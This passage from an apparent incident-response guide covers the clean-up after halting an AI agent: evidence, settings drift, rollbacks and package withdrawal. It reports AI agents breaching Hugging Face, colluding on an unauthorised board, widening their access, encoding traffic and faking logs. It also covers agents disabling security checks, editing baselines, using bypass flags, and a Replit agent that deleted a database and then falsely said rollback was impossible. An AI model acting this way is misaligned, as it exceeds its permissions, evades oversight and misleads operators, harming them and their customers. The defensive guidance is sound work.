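so about four are still missing. With numbers this small, chance alone could put the total anywhere from 46 to about 55.

The method assumes that the scan is equally likely to find an effect whether or not it is in the log, which is rarely true of software records. If the agent also created ten effects under an engineer's account, in a region that nobody scanned, both searches will miss them, and the estimate will stay at 50 when the true number is 60.

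Some errors push the estimate up instead. Logs record sent emails, which no scan of live systems can find, so including them lowers the share of effects found by both searches. Staff should count only the kinds of effect that both searches could detect. They also have to recognise when two entries describe the same effect. If they miss four of the 24 matches, the overlap falls to 20 and the estimate rises to 60.

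Shared blind spots are probably the bigger problem, so staff should treat 50 as closer to a minimum than a best guess. They have good reason to keep looking if there is a large gap between the estimate and the number found, and even a small gap is only weak evidence that the list is complete. *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cyber Risk Management* (2025), the current guide from the US standards agency NIST, recommends checking other potential targets as well as the systems known to be affected, and warns that a superficial search may let an incident continue unnoticed.

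### Preserving evidence during the clean-up

Removing one effect can destroy the evidence of others. Deleting a server also deletes its local logs, which may list other systems it contacted. In IT Brew's article on retiring agents, one security director describes cleaning up an agent's artifacts almost as if it "never existed." The executive who recommends the 60-day audit would deactivate the agent and archive its prompts and settings. Archiving is the better choice after a halt because staff may still be finding effects weeks later.

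In its guide, NIST advises organisations to balance quick recovery against a more thorough investigation. It recommends preserving the integrity and origin of evidence, taking into account possible prosecution and storage costs. NIST also warns that leaving an attacker active to gather evidence can be dangerous. The guide covers cyber incidents in general, and *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026) shows that NIST is still working out what AI incidents require.

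Staff can often stop an effect without erasing the evidence of it. They can save the text of a firewall rule before deleting it, and copy a server's disk after stopping the server. Memory is harder to save because the server has to keep running while staff copy it. If the server is harming customers, staff should stop it and accept losing the data in memory.

Some evidence is deleted automatically. By default, Claude Code deletes session transcripts from the user's machine after 30 days but keeps its memory files, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). The model's vendor may hold further records. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) describes how an affected outside service sees the harmful actions, while the vendor holds the logs that connect a session to an account. The deployer should therefore ask the vendor within the first few days to preserve its logs.

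SANS asks whether a company could prove that nobody had tampered with its files, or only say that it had found no sign of tampering. Staff can prove that nobody has tampered with the evidence by computing a fingerprint of each copy as they make it and storing the fingerprints where the people doing the clean-up can't change them. The copies may contain passwords and customer data, so they need restricted access and a deletion date.

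### Closing checks

Before declaring the clean-up finished, staff should do four things.

1. Repeat the scan and compare it with the first inventory. A new server or key suggests that something is still acting.
2. Repeat the test of each revoked credential.
3. Watch for at least one full cycle of the longest schedule the agent could have set. The nightly job needs one night, but a job that runs on the first of the month may need 31 days.
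4. Record what nobody can repair, such as the 35 emails or a confidential file that the agent read, and name the person responsible for any follow-up.

The shop can reopen for normal business before the third check ends, as long as someone watches for activity under the agent's accounts.

The person or program that did the clean-up should not run these checks. Lu proposes an independent verifier that looks for running processes, pending tasks and remaining access. Neither the agent nor the software that carried out the shutdown can change the verifier's criteria or records. The verifier also reports unresolved findings, and a pass covers only the conditions it tested.

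The closing statement should be equally narrow. Staff can support a statement such as "no server created under the agent's role since 1 September is still running in our three regions" if the audit log is complete for that period. "We removed everything the agent left" is almost impossible to support, because a single missed key would make it false. *Agent Operating Systems (AOS)* (2026) proposes writing a final closure record whenever an agent ends, with compensating actions or a remediation plan for any calls that could not be cancelled.

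### Stand-down drills

A deployer can practise much of this before an emergency. Homeland Security News Wire proposes a stand-down drill, in which an organisation tells its agents to stop, then checks that they have stopped and can no longer access its systems. The drill would be required before agents get any access to real systems, so it would have to run on a copy.

The drill has to test the agents as a group, because testing them one at a time can miss what they do together. In the July incident at Hugging Face, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were meant to work separately exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. OpenAI says these were research systems with reduced safeguards, so ordinary business agents may be less likely to do this. However, business agents often share queues and files by design.

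The proposed drill tests whether agents stop, and a deployer could extend it to cover what they leave behind. The shop could let several agents share a task on the copy, halt all but one, and see whether the remaining agent takes up the others' work. An organiser could also plant 20 harmless effects, such as unused keys and idle servers, some of them under an engineer's account. If staff who haven't seen the list find 17, they can then work out which records would have revealed the other three.

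## Restoring weakened security settings

An agent may have weakened an existing security setting before it was halted, for example by widening a firewall rule or a permission. An inventory of servers, keys and jobs can miss this kind of change because it doesn't create anything new. To find it, staff have to compare the system's current settings with the ones it should have.

### How an agent loosens a control

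An agent usually encounters a security control as an error that stops it from finishing its task. Suppose the shop's agent has to connect a new program to the orders database, but the firewall blocks the connection. The right fix is to allow only the program's address, but the agent has to find that address first, and it may change when the program restarts. The agent could instead allow every address on the internet, which would work on the first attempt.

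An agent that keeps adjusting permissions until the errors stop will tend to leave them too broad, because a permission that is too narrow produces an error and one that is too broad does not.

| Control | What holds up the task | Quick change | Narrower change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firewall | A program can't connect | Allow every address | Allow that program's address |
| Permission | The provider refuses a request | Grant administrator rights | Add the one missing permission |
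| File storage | A web page can't load a picture | Make all the files public | Make that picture public |
| Security check | A scan fails and blocks a deployment | Turn off the scan | Fix the fault, or exempt that one finding until a set date |
| Logging | Logs fill the disk and a program stops | Turn off logging | Move old logs elsewhere |

The agents that broke into Hugging Face widened their own access in similar ways. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026), a technology firm's summary of Hugging Face's report, describes how they started a pod that could reach all the files on its host machine. This gave them full control of the machine, which they then added to Hugging Face's private network. They were trying to steal test answers, so the case is poor evidence of how often an ordinary operations agent weakens security settings.

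### How often generated settings are insecure

Infrastructure code, the files that tools such as Terraform work from, often contains insecure settings. *GenSIaC* (2025), which aims to build models that write this code more safely, cites a large study by Saavedra and João in which 10.4% to 40.1% of infrastructure scripts, depending on the project, had at least one security weakness. It also cites two tests of AI-written code, both using models that are now several years old. About 40% of the code that GitHub's Copilot wrote for 89 scenarios was vulnerable, and ChatGPT's code fell short of minimum security standards in 16 of 21 cases.

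Security evaluations of AI-generated infrastructure code are probably "newer and thinner" than those of application code, as *Compared to What* (2026) describes them. *Evaluating and Preventing Security Smells in AI-Generated Ansible Code* (2026), which concerns a tool for configuring servers, goes further and says no known work had examined the security of such infrastructure code. It cites studies that found vulnerabilities in 45% to 62% of AI-generated code.

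These percentages don't show that AI models write worse settings than people do, since the studies examined different code with different methods. *Compared to What* makes a similar objection to studies that test only models. If a scanner finds an average of eight problems per resource, the model may write insecure settings, it may put more infrastructure into each file, or the scanner may flag almost everything. To tell these explanations apart, researchers have to run human-written templates through the same scanner. People's habits also affect what models write. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) cites a study that found security misconfigurations in open-source Kubernetes files, and models learn from files like these.

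None of these rates measures how often a working agent weakens a setting that somebody had already made safe. They are a good reason for a deployer to check its settings after a halt, but the deployer can't use them to estimate how many changes to expect.

### Why nobody notices

Companies mostly monitor their systems for failures, and loosening a security control often makes a failure go away. The program connects, the error count falls and the deployment finishes. The loosened control also doesn't keep a process running or raise the bill. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* notes that generated files can be valid and deployable and still violate a company's security policy.

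Some changes also hide others. If the agent turned off a security scan, the scan won't report a firewall rule that the agent loosened afterwards. If the agent turned off logging, staff may have no record of who connected through the firewall as a result.

According to noze, a provisioning error at Hugging Face had given a shared account full administrator rights, and nobody had corrected it for years. On 11 July, a single stolen credential for that account let the agents control several internal clusters. People had made this mistake, but a permission that an agent widened could go unnoticed for just as long.

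### Comparing the live system with a baseline

Configuration drift is any difference between a system's actual settings and its baseline, the approved record of what those settings should be. Staff should use the last baseline that a person approved before the agent's first day, and take it from a place the agent couldn't write to. If the only copy is in a repository the agent could change, they should check it against an older backup.

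They then export the live settings and compare the two. The export has to include every firewall rule and permission, even those missing from Terraform's list. Staff should also test what the settings allow in practice, for instance by trying to open a private file without logging in, because two rules that look harmless separately may together let an outsider in.

Some of the differences will be legitimate, since colleagues will have changed settings too. Suppose the comparison finds 60 differences, and 46 match changes that somebody requested and approved. The audit logs link 11 of the other 14 to the agent. Nobody can explain the last three, perhaps because an engineer fixed something in a hurry and never recorded it. If an unexplained change exposes something, staff should save the setting's current value before tightening it, so that they can restore it if whoever made the change turns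 up.

An approved change may still be unsafe. For example, a reviewer may have approved the agent's request for administrator rights because the agent said the task needed them. Staff should therefore recheck any approved change that the agent proposed.

### Restoring settings without causing an outage

Programs may have come to depend on the weakened settings, so restoring every setting at once would be quick but could make those programs fail. Staff should normally restore logging first, so that they can see what uses each opening and what fails when they close it. They should then close openings to the internet, make public storage private, remove excessive permissions and turn disabled checks back on, in that order.

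Staff add each narrower setting before they remove the broad one it replaces. For a permission, for example, they can look up which rights the program has used in the past month, grant only those, and then remove the rest. A month's records will miss a right the program needs only for the annual accounts, so someone should be ready to add it later.

A disabled check was probably failing for a reason, so if staff simply turn it on again, it will block every deployment, including urgent repairs. They can first run it in a mode that reports faults without blocking anything, fix what it finds, and then let it block deployments again. They should also scan everything that went live while the check was off.

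If an opening exposes customer data or someone is already using it, staff should close it immediately and accept an outage.

### The shop's firewall rule

Suppose the shop's agent changed the firewall at 13:05 so that the code it was about to deploy on one of the six new servers could reach the orders database. The baseline allowed connections only from the old web server, but the agent's rule allows them from any address. Staff find the rule at 14:30.

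If staff delete the agent's firewall rule straight away, the new server will lose the database and customers won't be able to order. They should first add a rule for the new server's address, then delete the agent's rule and place a test order. They then try to reach the database from a mobile phone's connection, which the firewall should now refuse. Many firewalls let existing connections continue after a rule changes, so staff also have to disconnect anyone who came in through the agent's rule.

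The database was open for 85 minutes. To find out whether anyone got in, staff can check the database's own record of logins and the network flow log, which lists the addresses that connected and how much data each received. Suppose 200 unknown addresses connected, and 199 of them received less than a kilobyte. Those were probably automated scanners that never logged in. The other address received 40 megabytes, far too much for a refused login. Staff should assume that someone copied customer data, change the database passwords, and look for accounts or records that the visitor may have added.

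Hugging Face also checked its network flow logs, which, according to noze, ruled out bulk extraction from an internal database that the agents had read. But a simple search of logs can miss a lot. The agents had encoded their traffic, and a plain search found only a quarter of the secrets that staff recovered after decoding it. If the shop's flow log was off or kept only a sample of connections, finding nothing suspicious would prove little.

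### When the agent also changed the baseline

Some companies correct drift with a program that compares the live settings with the recorded ones every few minutes and resets any live setting that differs. If the shop's agent had changed only the live firewall, such a program would have closed the opening before staff found it.

If the agent changed the record, as agents that manage infrastructure through code often do, the program would enforce that change and undo the staff's repair. In this version of the shop's case, the program runs every five minutes, so the repair would last five minutes at most.

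| Time | Event | Recorded rule | Live rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13:00 | Nothing has changed | Old web server only | Old web server only |
| 13:05 | The agent edits the record | Any address | Old web server only |
| 13:10 | The program "corrects" the firewall | Any address | Any address |
| 14:30 | Staff close the opening by hand | Any address | New web server only |
| 14:35 | The program opens it again | Any address | Any address |

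Between 13:10 and 14:30, the program would also report no drift, because the record matched the firewall's settings. Staff who relied on that report would conclude that the agent had not changed the firewall.

Staff should pause the program, correct the record, apply it to the live firewall and then resume the program. Replacing the whole file with yesterday's version would erase any changes colleagues have made since, so staff should reverse only the agent's lines. They should also check the program's own settings, because the agent may have set it to ignore certain rules. If the agent changed a shared template, staff have to find every system that uses it. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* warns that a misconfiguration in a reusable template can spread across environments and customers.

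The best protection is to have a person approve every change to the baseline and to keep an approved copy where no agent can edit it. Approval would slow down routine changes, so a deployer could require it only for changes to firewalls, permissions, storage access, security checks and logging.

### Repairing or rebuilding

Staff can repair settings one by one only if they can tell which changes are harmful. Hugging Face's staff couldn't always do this. The agents had scattered code from the test across the company's systems, and staff couldn't distinguish it from real rootkits, programs that hide an intruder's presence on a machine. Lee, a co-author of Cloud Security Alliance's *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026), writes for SANS that the company rebuilt about a third of its infrastructure from clean images, saved copies of a server's software known to be sound.

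The agents' other traces were also confusing. Help Net Security's *Hugging Face breach reignites open-weights debate, raises liability questions* (2026) mentions thousands of lines of invented log text and repeated attempts at actions that had already succeeded. An investigator could spend days tracing an action that never happened, so the Cloud Security Alliance (2026), in the release that accompanied the post-mortem, recommends rebuilding from known-good images rather than reconstructing steps that the agent may have hallucinated.

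An investigation is still necessary after rebuilding, because a new server has no record of what the agents read on the old one. Hugging Face also reconstructed about 17,600 of their actions, according to the company's summary quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026). It used its own records and logs retrieved from an outside machine the agents were using. A deployer should find this easier with its own agent, because it already has the tool log.

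The company also didn't have to rebuild everything the agents could reach. The agents had gained the right to change its source code, but noze says a review found no unauthorised changes, and the published packages matched their expected fingerprints. Checking against a reliable fingerprint takes much less work than rebuilding. A running server is harder to check because its files and memory change constantly.

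A rough calculation can help with the choice. Let *p* be the chance that a repair misses something harmful, and *L* the loss if it does. If rebuilding leaves nothing harmful behind, it is cheaper on average when

*p* × *L* > cost of rebuilding − cost of repair

If a repair costs $600, a rebuild costs $3,000 and a missed change would cost $50,000, rebuilding is better when *p* is above 4.8%. Staff can rarely estimate *p* that precisely, but they may well know whether it is closer to 1% or 20%.

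A rebuilt server can also be unsafe, because it has the same weaknesses as its image and approved settings. If Hugging Face had restored its old baseline exactly, the shared account would have had full administrator rights again.

OpenAI had a similar experience after it rebuilt its Artifactory server in early July. The agents regained internet access by getting a legitimate part of the new server to send requests for them. Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company had believed the problem was fixed and had resumed training. Its agents were still running, so they could look for a new route. A halted agent can't do that, but another agent or an intruder could find the same route later, so staff should fix the weakness in the baseline before rebuilding from it.

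Repairing the shop's firewall rule is enough, because staff know the old value and can test the new one. If the visitor who received 40 megabytes also logged in to the database server as an administrator, staff should rebuild the server and restore the data from a copy made before 13:05, then check the later orders and re-enter them. They will do this faster if they have practised. The Cloud Security Alliance advised companies to test recovery from known-good images within a month of its report.

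## Rolling back code and data that others have built on

The shop's staff could repair the firewall quickly because they knew the old rule and nobody wanted to keep the new one. Code and data are harder to restore because colleagues and customers keep adding to them after the agent's change. Returning to an earlier version can erase that later work or break it.

### Reverting, redeploying and restoring

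Engineers use "rollback" for several operations that fix different things. A commit is a set of code changes saved together in a repository.

| Operation | What it changes | What it leaves alone |
|---|---|---|
| Reverting a commit | The repository, by adding a new commit that cancels the old one | The running program and the data |
| Redeploying an earlier version | The running program | The repository and the data |
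| Restoring data | The contents of the database | The repository and the running program |

To remove the code that the shop's agent deployed at 13:20, staff would normally redeploy the previous version first, because that is the fastest way to stop the bad code running. They would then revert the commit so that the next deployment doesn't bring it back. Neither step corrects the records that the code wrote while it was live.

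Reverting an agent's commit can fail if colleagues have since edited the same lines. Git then reports a conflict, and somebody has to choose which lines to keep. A revert can also succeed but cause a fault, for instance if a colleague's new page uses a function that the commit added. Staff should therefore test a revert like any other change.

### When the database has changed too

Even a perfect revert of the code can take a service down if the database's schema, meaning its tables and columns, has changed. Suppose the agent's 13:20 release also renamed the customer table's "phone" column to "mobile". If staff redeploy the old code, it will query a "phone" column that no longer exists, and every page that loads a customer will fail. Renaming the column back would fix this. If the agent had deleted the column, staff could add it back, but it would be empty.

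Programmers can avoid this by making the change in stages and keeping both columns for a while.

| Stage | Columns | What the code does | Can the old code return? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Both | Uses "phone" only | Yes |
| 2 | Both | Writes to both, reads "phone" | Yes |
| 3 | Both, after copying the older numbers across | Writes to both, reads "mobile" | Yes |
| 4 | "mobile" only | Uses "mobile" only | Not until staff rebuild "phone" |

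The last stage can wait for weeks, until nobody expects to need the old code. The shop could let an agent carry out the first three stages and leave the deletion to a person. The drawbacks are that the code is more complicated in the meantime, and the two columns can end up with different data if a forgotten program writes to only one of them.

A feature flag is a setting that tells running code which of two paths to take. If the agent's new checkout page is behind a flag, staff can switch back to the old page in seconds without deploying anything. This works only while the old page is still compatible with the database, so flags should be used with staged schema changes. Switching back also doesn't remove data the new page has already written.

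These precautions assume that the agent is connected to the intended database. Prisma, which makes database tools, describes a case in which a request about a single schema field led to the deletion of 87 tables because a settings file pointed to the production database. Prisma adds that when a warning blocks an unattended command, the tool's error message may name the option that bypasses the warning, and an agent trying to finish its task will use it.

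### Restoring the shop's database

The agent altered 1,800 rows after 13:00, and staff have since edited 240 of them. The shop has a snapshot from 13:00. Suppose it is 15:00 and customers have placed 500 orders since the snapshot.

| Data | Restore the whole snapshot | Repair only the agent's rows |
|---|---|---|
| 1,560 altered rows that nobody has edited since | Correct | Correct |
| 240 altered rows that staff have edited | Back to 13:00, without the staff's edits | Unchanged until a person decides |
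| 500 later orders | Erased | Kept |

Point-in-time recovery would reduce the loss slightly. The database keeps a log of every change as well as periodic full copies, so staff can rebuild it as it was at any second within the retention period. They could restore it to the second before the agent's first change instead of to 13:00, but they would still lose everything after that second.

Selective repair is usually better when customers are still using the system. Staff restore the snapshot as a separate database and leave the live one running. For each of the 1,800 rows, a program compares the current value with the value the agent wrote. If they match, it puts back the 13:00 value. If they differ, it adds the row to a list for staff. The program must compare and write in one transaction, or it could overwrite an edit that a colleague makes between the two steps.

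The 240 listed rows need human judgement because the right value may be in neither copy. Suppose the agent raised the price of a kettle from $40 to $50, and a colleague then applied a 10% discount, bringing it to $45. Restoring $40 would lose the discount and leaving $45 would keep the agent's error, so the right price is probably $36. If the colleague had edited only the description, staff could restore the price and keep the new text. At two minutes a row, the list would take one person eight hours.

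The repair also misses anything other programs produced from the wrong values, such as a stock order based on the altered prices. To find these effects, staff need to know who or what read the altered rows. Researchers have built several systems that record these reads.

### Rewinding everything and replaying the users' work

*Undo for Operators* (Brown and Patterson, 2003) describes an email service built so that its operator can undo a mistake without losing the mail that arrived afterwards. The operator first rewinds all stored data, including the operating system, to a point before the fault, then repairs its cause, such as a badly configured spam filter. The system then replays the users' later requests on the repaired service.

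Replay works because the system records what users asked for. A proxy, a program between the users and the mail server, turns each request into a "verb", such as "deliver this message", and saves it in a log. If the system copied back the server's stored results instead, it would also bring back the fault. The operator can also delete verbs before the replay. At the shop, staff would rewind to 13:00, delete the agent's requests and replay the 500 orders.

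Users may already have seen results that the replay changes. For example, the corrected spam filter may block a message that someone has read. The system compares what each user originally saw with the new result, and usually puts an explanatory note in the mailbox if something is missing or altered. If the user later deleted or overwrote something because of what they saw, the system can cancel that action and let them decide again. It also delays final notices of failed delivery, typically by four hours, so that the operator can fix the fault and deliver the mail before a notice goes out.

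Brown and Patterson tested the system with a simulated peak load for 10,000 users. The system added between 62 milliseconds, for an empty mail-sending session, and 484 milliseconds, for the median mail-reading session. After subtracting the effect of a bug, they estimated that the log would grow by 0.45 GB a day for every 1,000 users. Rewinding took almost ten minutes. The storage device's own restore function took eight seconds, but the operator could not undo that restore.

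Replay was the slow part, running only 1.3 times as fast as the original traffic, so a full day at peak load would take about 18 hours to replay. The researchers attributed this mostly to opening and closing a connection for every request, which better software could avoid. They did not test whether the tool helps real operators. The email-specific code took one person about two months and covers only 13 kinds of request. A shop's website would need its own version.

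### Re-running only the affected actions

Replaying everything is wasteful if the bad change affected only a few records. Kim and colleagues (2010), in *Intrusion Recovery Using Selective Re-execution*, introduced Retro, which repairs a single Linux machine after an attack. While the machine is working normally, Retro logs the programs' system calls, which are their requests to the operating system to open a file, start another program and so on. It also takes regular snapshots of the files. After an attack, it works as follows:

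1. The administrator identifies the attacker's first action.
2. Retro restores the files that this action affected.
3. It re-runs the legitimate programs that read those files, leaving out the attack.
4. If a program now produces a different result, Retro finds the programs that used the old result and repairs them in the same way.

Retro skips any program whose inputs are the same as before. In one test, where an attacker had changed a password, this check reduced the number of processes Retro had to repair from 430 to one.

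Retro repaired all the damage from ten attacks, two of which the researchers recorded on a machine they left open to real attackers. It repaired six without any human decisions. The hardest case was an attack that replaced the login program, because the administrator would have had to ask users to repeat their sessions by hand. Kim and colleagues concede that this would be impractical on a real system.

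Protection slows programs and uses storage even if nothing goes wrong. Programs took 35% to 127% longer to run, and the logs grew by 4 to 150 GB a day, depending on the work. The highest figures came from deliberately demanding workloads on a single processor core, and a spare core reduced the slowdown considerably.

Warp applies the same idea to websites. *Intrusion Recovery for Database-backed Web Applications* (Chandra, Kim and colleagues, 2011) describes how it keeps old versions of each database row, so it can restore individual rows while the site stays open. It records every page request and database query, and an extension in each user's browser records what they type. If a repair changes a page, Warp opens the corrected page in a browser on the server and re-enters the user's original text.

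The researchers tested Warp on MediaWiki, the software that runs Wikipedia, in six scenarios with 100 users each. Five were attacks, and in the sixth an administrator accidentally gave a user access, which the user then used to edit pages. Warp repaired all six. Four repairs needed no decisions from users, one needed decisions from three users, and the repair of the administrator's mistake needed a decision from one user. Warp reduced the number of requests the server could handle by 24–27% and stored 2–3.2 GB a day, so ninety days of records would fill less than 300 GB, which is cheap to store. These results may not carry over from MediaWiki to a busy online shop.

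In a smaller test, closer to the problem of the 240 rows, an attack altered pages that eight users then edited. Warp preserved the users' edits without asking anyone when the attack had only added text, but all eight users had to decide what to do when it had replaced the whole page. Warp saves such questions until the user next logs in, and meanwhile continues with the rest of the repair.

Warp can also fail to flag a case that a person should decide. The researchers give the example of a bank page that showed the wrong balance. If the user's typing still fits the corrected page, Warp replays it and flags nothing, unless a programmer has written a check for that page. At the shop, if a colleague read "$50" at the top of a page and typed "$45" into an empty box, Warp would enter $45 again. Warp also can't undo the disclosure of private data, although it can help find the affected users.

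### Repair across several services

An agent's changes often spread to services that other companies run. *Asynchronous intrusion recovery for interconnected web services* (Chandra, Kim and Zeldovich, 2013) describes Aire, a system that passes repairs from one service to the next even if some of them are unavailable at the time. In the paper's example, an online shop is connected to separate services for customer records, accounts, signatures and billing. If the billing service is down, the shop shouldn't have to postpone its own repair, but the data in the two services will be inconsistent until billing is repaired too. The shop also can't make a supplier install recovery software.

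Another difficulty is working out which request caused which change when a server handles many at once. *Ancora* (2025) isolates the system calls that a single malicious request set off. *Sanare* uses a deep learning model to match web requests with database changes. Its developers say existing recovery systems require changes to an application's source code, but Warp ran MediaWiki without changing its source code. Warp did need 89 lines of notes about MediaWiki's 42 tables and changes to the software around it. A learned match avoids some of this work, but a wrong match could undo a customer's order.

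### What to record about an agent's work

Retro, Warp and Brown and Patterson's system all predate today's agents. To use their methods after halting one, a deployer would need these records:

- the agent's run ID, attached to every change it makes
- the previous value of every row it changes
- a list of the programs and people that later read those rows, and what they did next
- the original inputs to those later actions, including the time, any random numbers and replies from outside services.

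An administrator using Retro has to find the attacker's first action, which can be difficult. This is easier with an agent, whose tool log should list its actions in order.

Re-running a program is harder if it contains a model. Suppose a second agent, which nobody has halted, read the altered prices and ordered stock. If the recovery program ran this agent again, the model's output might differ for reasons unrelated to the prices, and the agent could place another real order. It would be safer to reuse the agent's recorded outputs wherever its inputs haven't changed, and leave the rest to staff.

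Recording every read across a company would be expensive, and the logs would contain a lot of customer data. A reasonable compromise is to keep run IDs and old values for all tables, and to record reads only for tables that hold prices, payments or permissions.

### Two deleted databases

Few deployers have any of these systems, so after a serious loss they depend on ordinary backups. In July 2025, Replit's agent deleted Jason Lemkin's production database while he was building an application, then wrongly told him that a rollback was impossible. According to SaaStr, Lemkin's company, the database held 1,206 records of executives and at least 1,196 company profiles.

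Replit's documentation, quoted by The Stack, already said that a rollback includes database changes. In IT Brew's *How reversible is an agentic mistake?*, a Replit spokesperson said that the agent had "hallucinated" and that checkpoints, which are saved versions of the application, had made the recovery possible. Fortune (2025) reports that Lemkin recovered the data manually, which may just mean that he started the rollback himself. LatestLY reproduces his posts from 18 July, which include both his complaint and his report that the rollback had worked, so he probably had the data back within a day.

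Replit's rollback discards everything after the checkpoint, including the conversation with the agent. In a live shop, it would erase later orders as well as evidence of what the agent did, so staff should export both before rolling back.

The deletion at DataTalks.Club, a site that offers data engineering courses, happened during a clean-up. Grigorev writes in *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More* that he was using Claude Code to set up a new website with Terraform on the evening of 26 February 2026. Terraform began to create everything again because its list of existing resources was still on his old laptop. Grigorev stopped it partway and asked the agent to delete the duplicates.

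Grigorev then copied the old list across so that the agent could compare the two. The agent replaced the new list with the old one, which Grigorev didn't notice, and then proposed to delete everything on the list with a single command. He let it run the command. At about 11 pm, this deleted the production database, the network and the servers, along with the automatic backups he had been counting on. Fortune (2026) traces the accident to a setup mistake on the new laptop, but that mistake alone had only created some duplicates. The serious damage came from letting the same agent clean up with access to production.

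Grigorev rebuilt much of the infrastructure fairly quickly because his Terraform files described it, but he couldn't use them to recreate two and a half years of students' work. As at PocketOS, the provider had a copy that the customer couldn't see, and AWS restored it about 24 hours after the deletion. One table alone contained 1,943,200 rows.

| | Replit | DataTalks.Club |
|---|---|---|
| What the agent said | Recovery was impossible | The database was gone |
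| Where the data came from | A checkpoint that Lemkin could restore himself | A snapshot that only AWS could restore |
| Time without the data | Probably less than a day | About 24 hours |
| Possible remaining loss | Changes after the checkpoint | Work submitted after the last backup |

The nightly backup had run at 2 am, 21 hours before the deletion. If AWS restored that one, anything students submitted during the day would be missing. Grigorev says all the homework assignments were visible again, but doesn't mention this gap in his post or in the interview, Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?*

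He now keeps separate backups that Terraform can't delete, and agents no longer run Terraform commands. Every night, a program builds a new database from the latest backup and checks that it can read a table, which takes 20 to 30 minutes. This gives him a recent copy that is ready to start, and he will find out within a day if the backups stop working.

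## Withdrawing published software packages

The shop can restore its own code and data, but the software package its agent published at 13:30 may already be on other companies' computers. A package is reusable code that programmers download from a public registry, such as PyPI for Python or npm for JavaScript, and build into their own programs. Staff can usually withdraw a package from a registry, but this does not remove copies others have made.

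### Where the copies go

Suppose the package is a small library that trading partners use to send orders to the shop, and the agent uploaded version 2.4.1. A partner may run a mirror, a server that keeps its own copies of packages and supplies them to the partner's machines. Each machine that installs the package usually keeps another copy in a cache. The partner's project may also have a lockfile, which lists the exact version of every package to install, usually with a fingerprint of each file. When the partner builds its program, the package's code becomes part of the finished product, which runs on the partner's servers.

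The publisher may be able to delete a package version, which removes its files from the registry, or yank it, which leaves the files available but marks the version so that new installations avoid it.

| Where the copy or record is | After a yank | After a deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Registry | Files remain, but new installations normally choose another version | Files are gone |
| Mirror | Copy remains, and the mirror may not show the mark | Copy may remain |
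| Cache | Copy remains | Copy remains |
| Lockfile | Still installs 2.4.1 | Installation fails unless a mirror or cache has a copy |
| Finished build | Contains the code until someone rebuilds it | The same |
| Running system | Runs the code until someone replaces it | The same |

Yanking is designed to keep existing lockfiles working. Under the Python Packaging User Guide's *File Yanking*, a person's new request for a yanked file should fail as if the file did not exist, but a computer repeating an earlier choice should still get the file. *PEP 592* (Stufft, 2019), the proposal that brought yanking to Python, explains that this avoids breaking the projects of people who chose an exact version.

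Cached copies of a package remain after it is withdrawn because build tools don't need to check them against the registry. Sonatype runs Maven Central, the main registry for Java. Its *Can I change, modify, delete, remove, or update a component on Central?* explains that Java tools download a release once and then use the local copy.

A mirror can keep supplying a package for years. *Go Supply Chain Attack* (Boychenko, 2025) describes a malicious Go package whose name imitated BoltDB, a widely used database. After Google's public mirror had copied the package, the attackers replaced the original on GitHub with harmless code. Anyone who inspected GitHub would have found nothing wrong, but the mirror supplied the malicious copy from 2021 until February 2025, according to TechSpot. Snyk, a security company, quotes a statement that the package is now gone from both GitHub and the mirror. A mirror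 can also keep supplying a bad release after an honest publisher deletes it from GitHub.

### What each registry allows

The rules for withdrawing a package differ enough between registries that staff should look them up before an agent gets permission to publish. The table also covers crates.io, the registry for the Rust language.

| Registry | Can the publisher delete it? | Milder option |
|---|---|---|
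| npm | Within 72 hours, if no other package in the registry depends on it. Later, only if it also has a single owner and had fewer than 300 downloads in the past week | Deprecate it, so that users can still install it but see a warning |
| PyPI | Yes, but PyPI advises doing so sparingly | Yank it |
| crates.io | Not a single version. An owner can delete a whole package within 72 hours, and later in limited cases | Yank it |
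| Maven Central | No | Publish a corrected version |
| Go mirror | Usually not, even if the original is gone | Retract it by publishing a new version that lists the bad one |

Under npm's policy, the shop could lose the right to delete its package within minutes. If another company published a package at 13:50 that depends on the shop's package, staff could no longer remove the shop's package at 14:30 without the registry's help. On Maven Central, they could not remove it at all. Sonatype's *Immutability of Published Components* advises publishing a fix and announcing it to users.

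Go's retraction is similar to a yank. Go's tools won't upgrade a program to a retracted version automatically, but programs that already depend on it can still download it. Binet (2021) asked in *how to purge invalid tags from GOPROXY?* how to remove versions from the mirror. Jay Conrod of Google replied that this usually wasn't possible, because builds have to keep working if the original disappears.

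None of the five lets a publisher reuse a version number for different code. On PyPI, this follows from a ban on reusing file names. The shop therefore has to give its corrected package a new number, such as 2.4.2. The rule helps the clean-up, because anyone who finds 2.4.1 on a machine knows which code it is.

### Why registries restrict deletion

In March 2016 a programmer withdrew all his packages from npm after a dispute over the name of one of them. They included left-pad, a few lines of code that add characters to the start of a piece of text. Many widely used programs relied on it, often through other packages, and developers could not build those programs without it. npm restored left-pad within hours. It then apologised for failing to protect its users and changed its policy so that publishers could still remove a version less than 24 hours old, but older versions were harder to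 remove.

The current 72-hour rule allows more time but blocks removal of any package that others depend on. npm (2020) explained that people often publish things by mistake, and that removing a package harms nobody else's build if nothing depends on it.

Correcting a release in place would cause a different problem. Sonatype gives the example of a company whose critical code works around a bug in a mathematics library. If the library's author fixed the bug without changing the version number, the company's workaround would start to introduce an error. The author can't check for this because they don't know who uses the library.

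The arguments for keeping published versions are much weaker for malware. If a lockfile specifies a version that steals passwords, it is better for the build to fail. Registries therefore remove malicious packages that they would otherwise keep. After a phishing attack, PyPI (2025) reported that attackers had uploaded two releases of the package num2words and that both had been removed. The Go project has an address for reporting malicious versions in its mirror. Sonatype's published rule against removal includes no exception for malware, though its operators may well make one.

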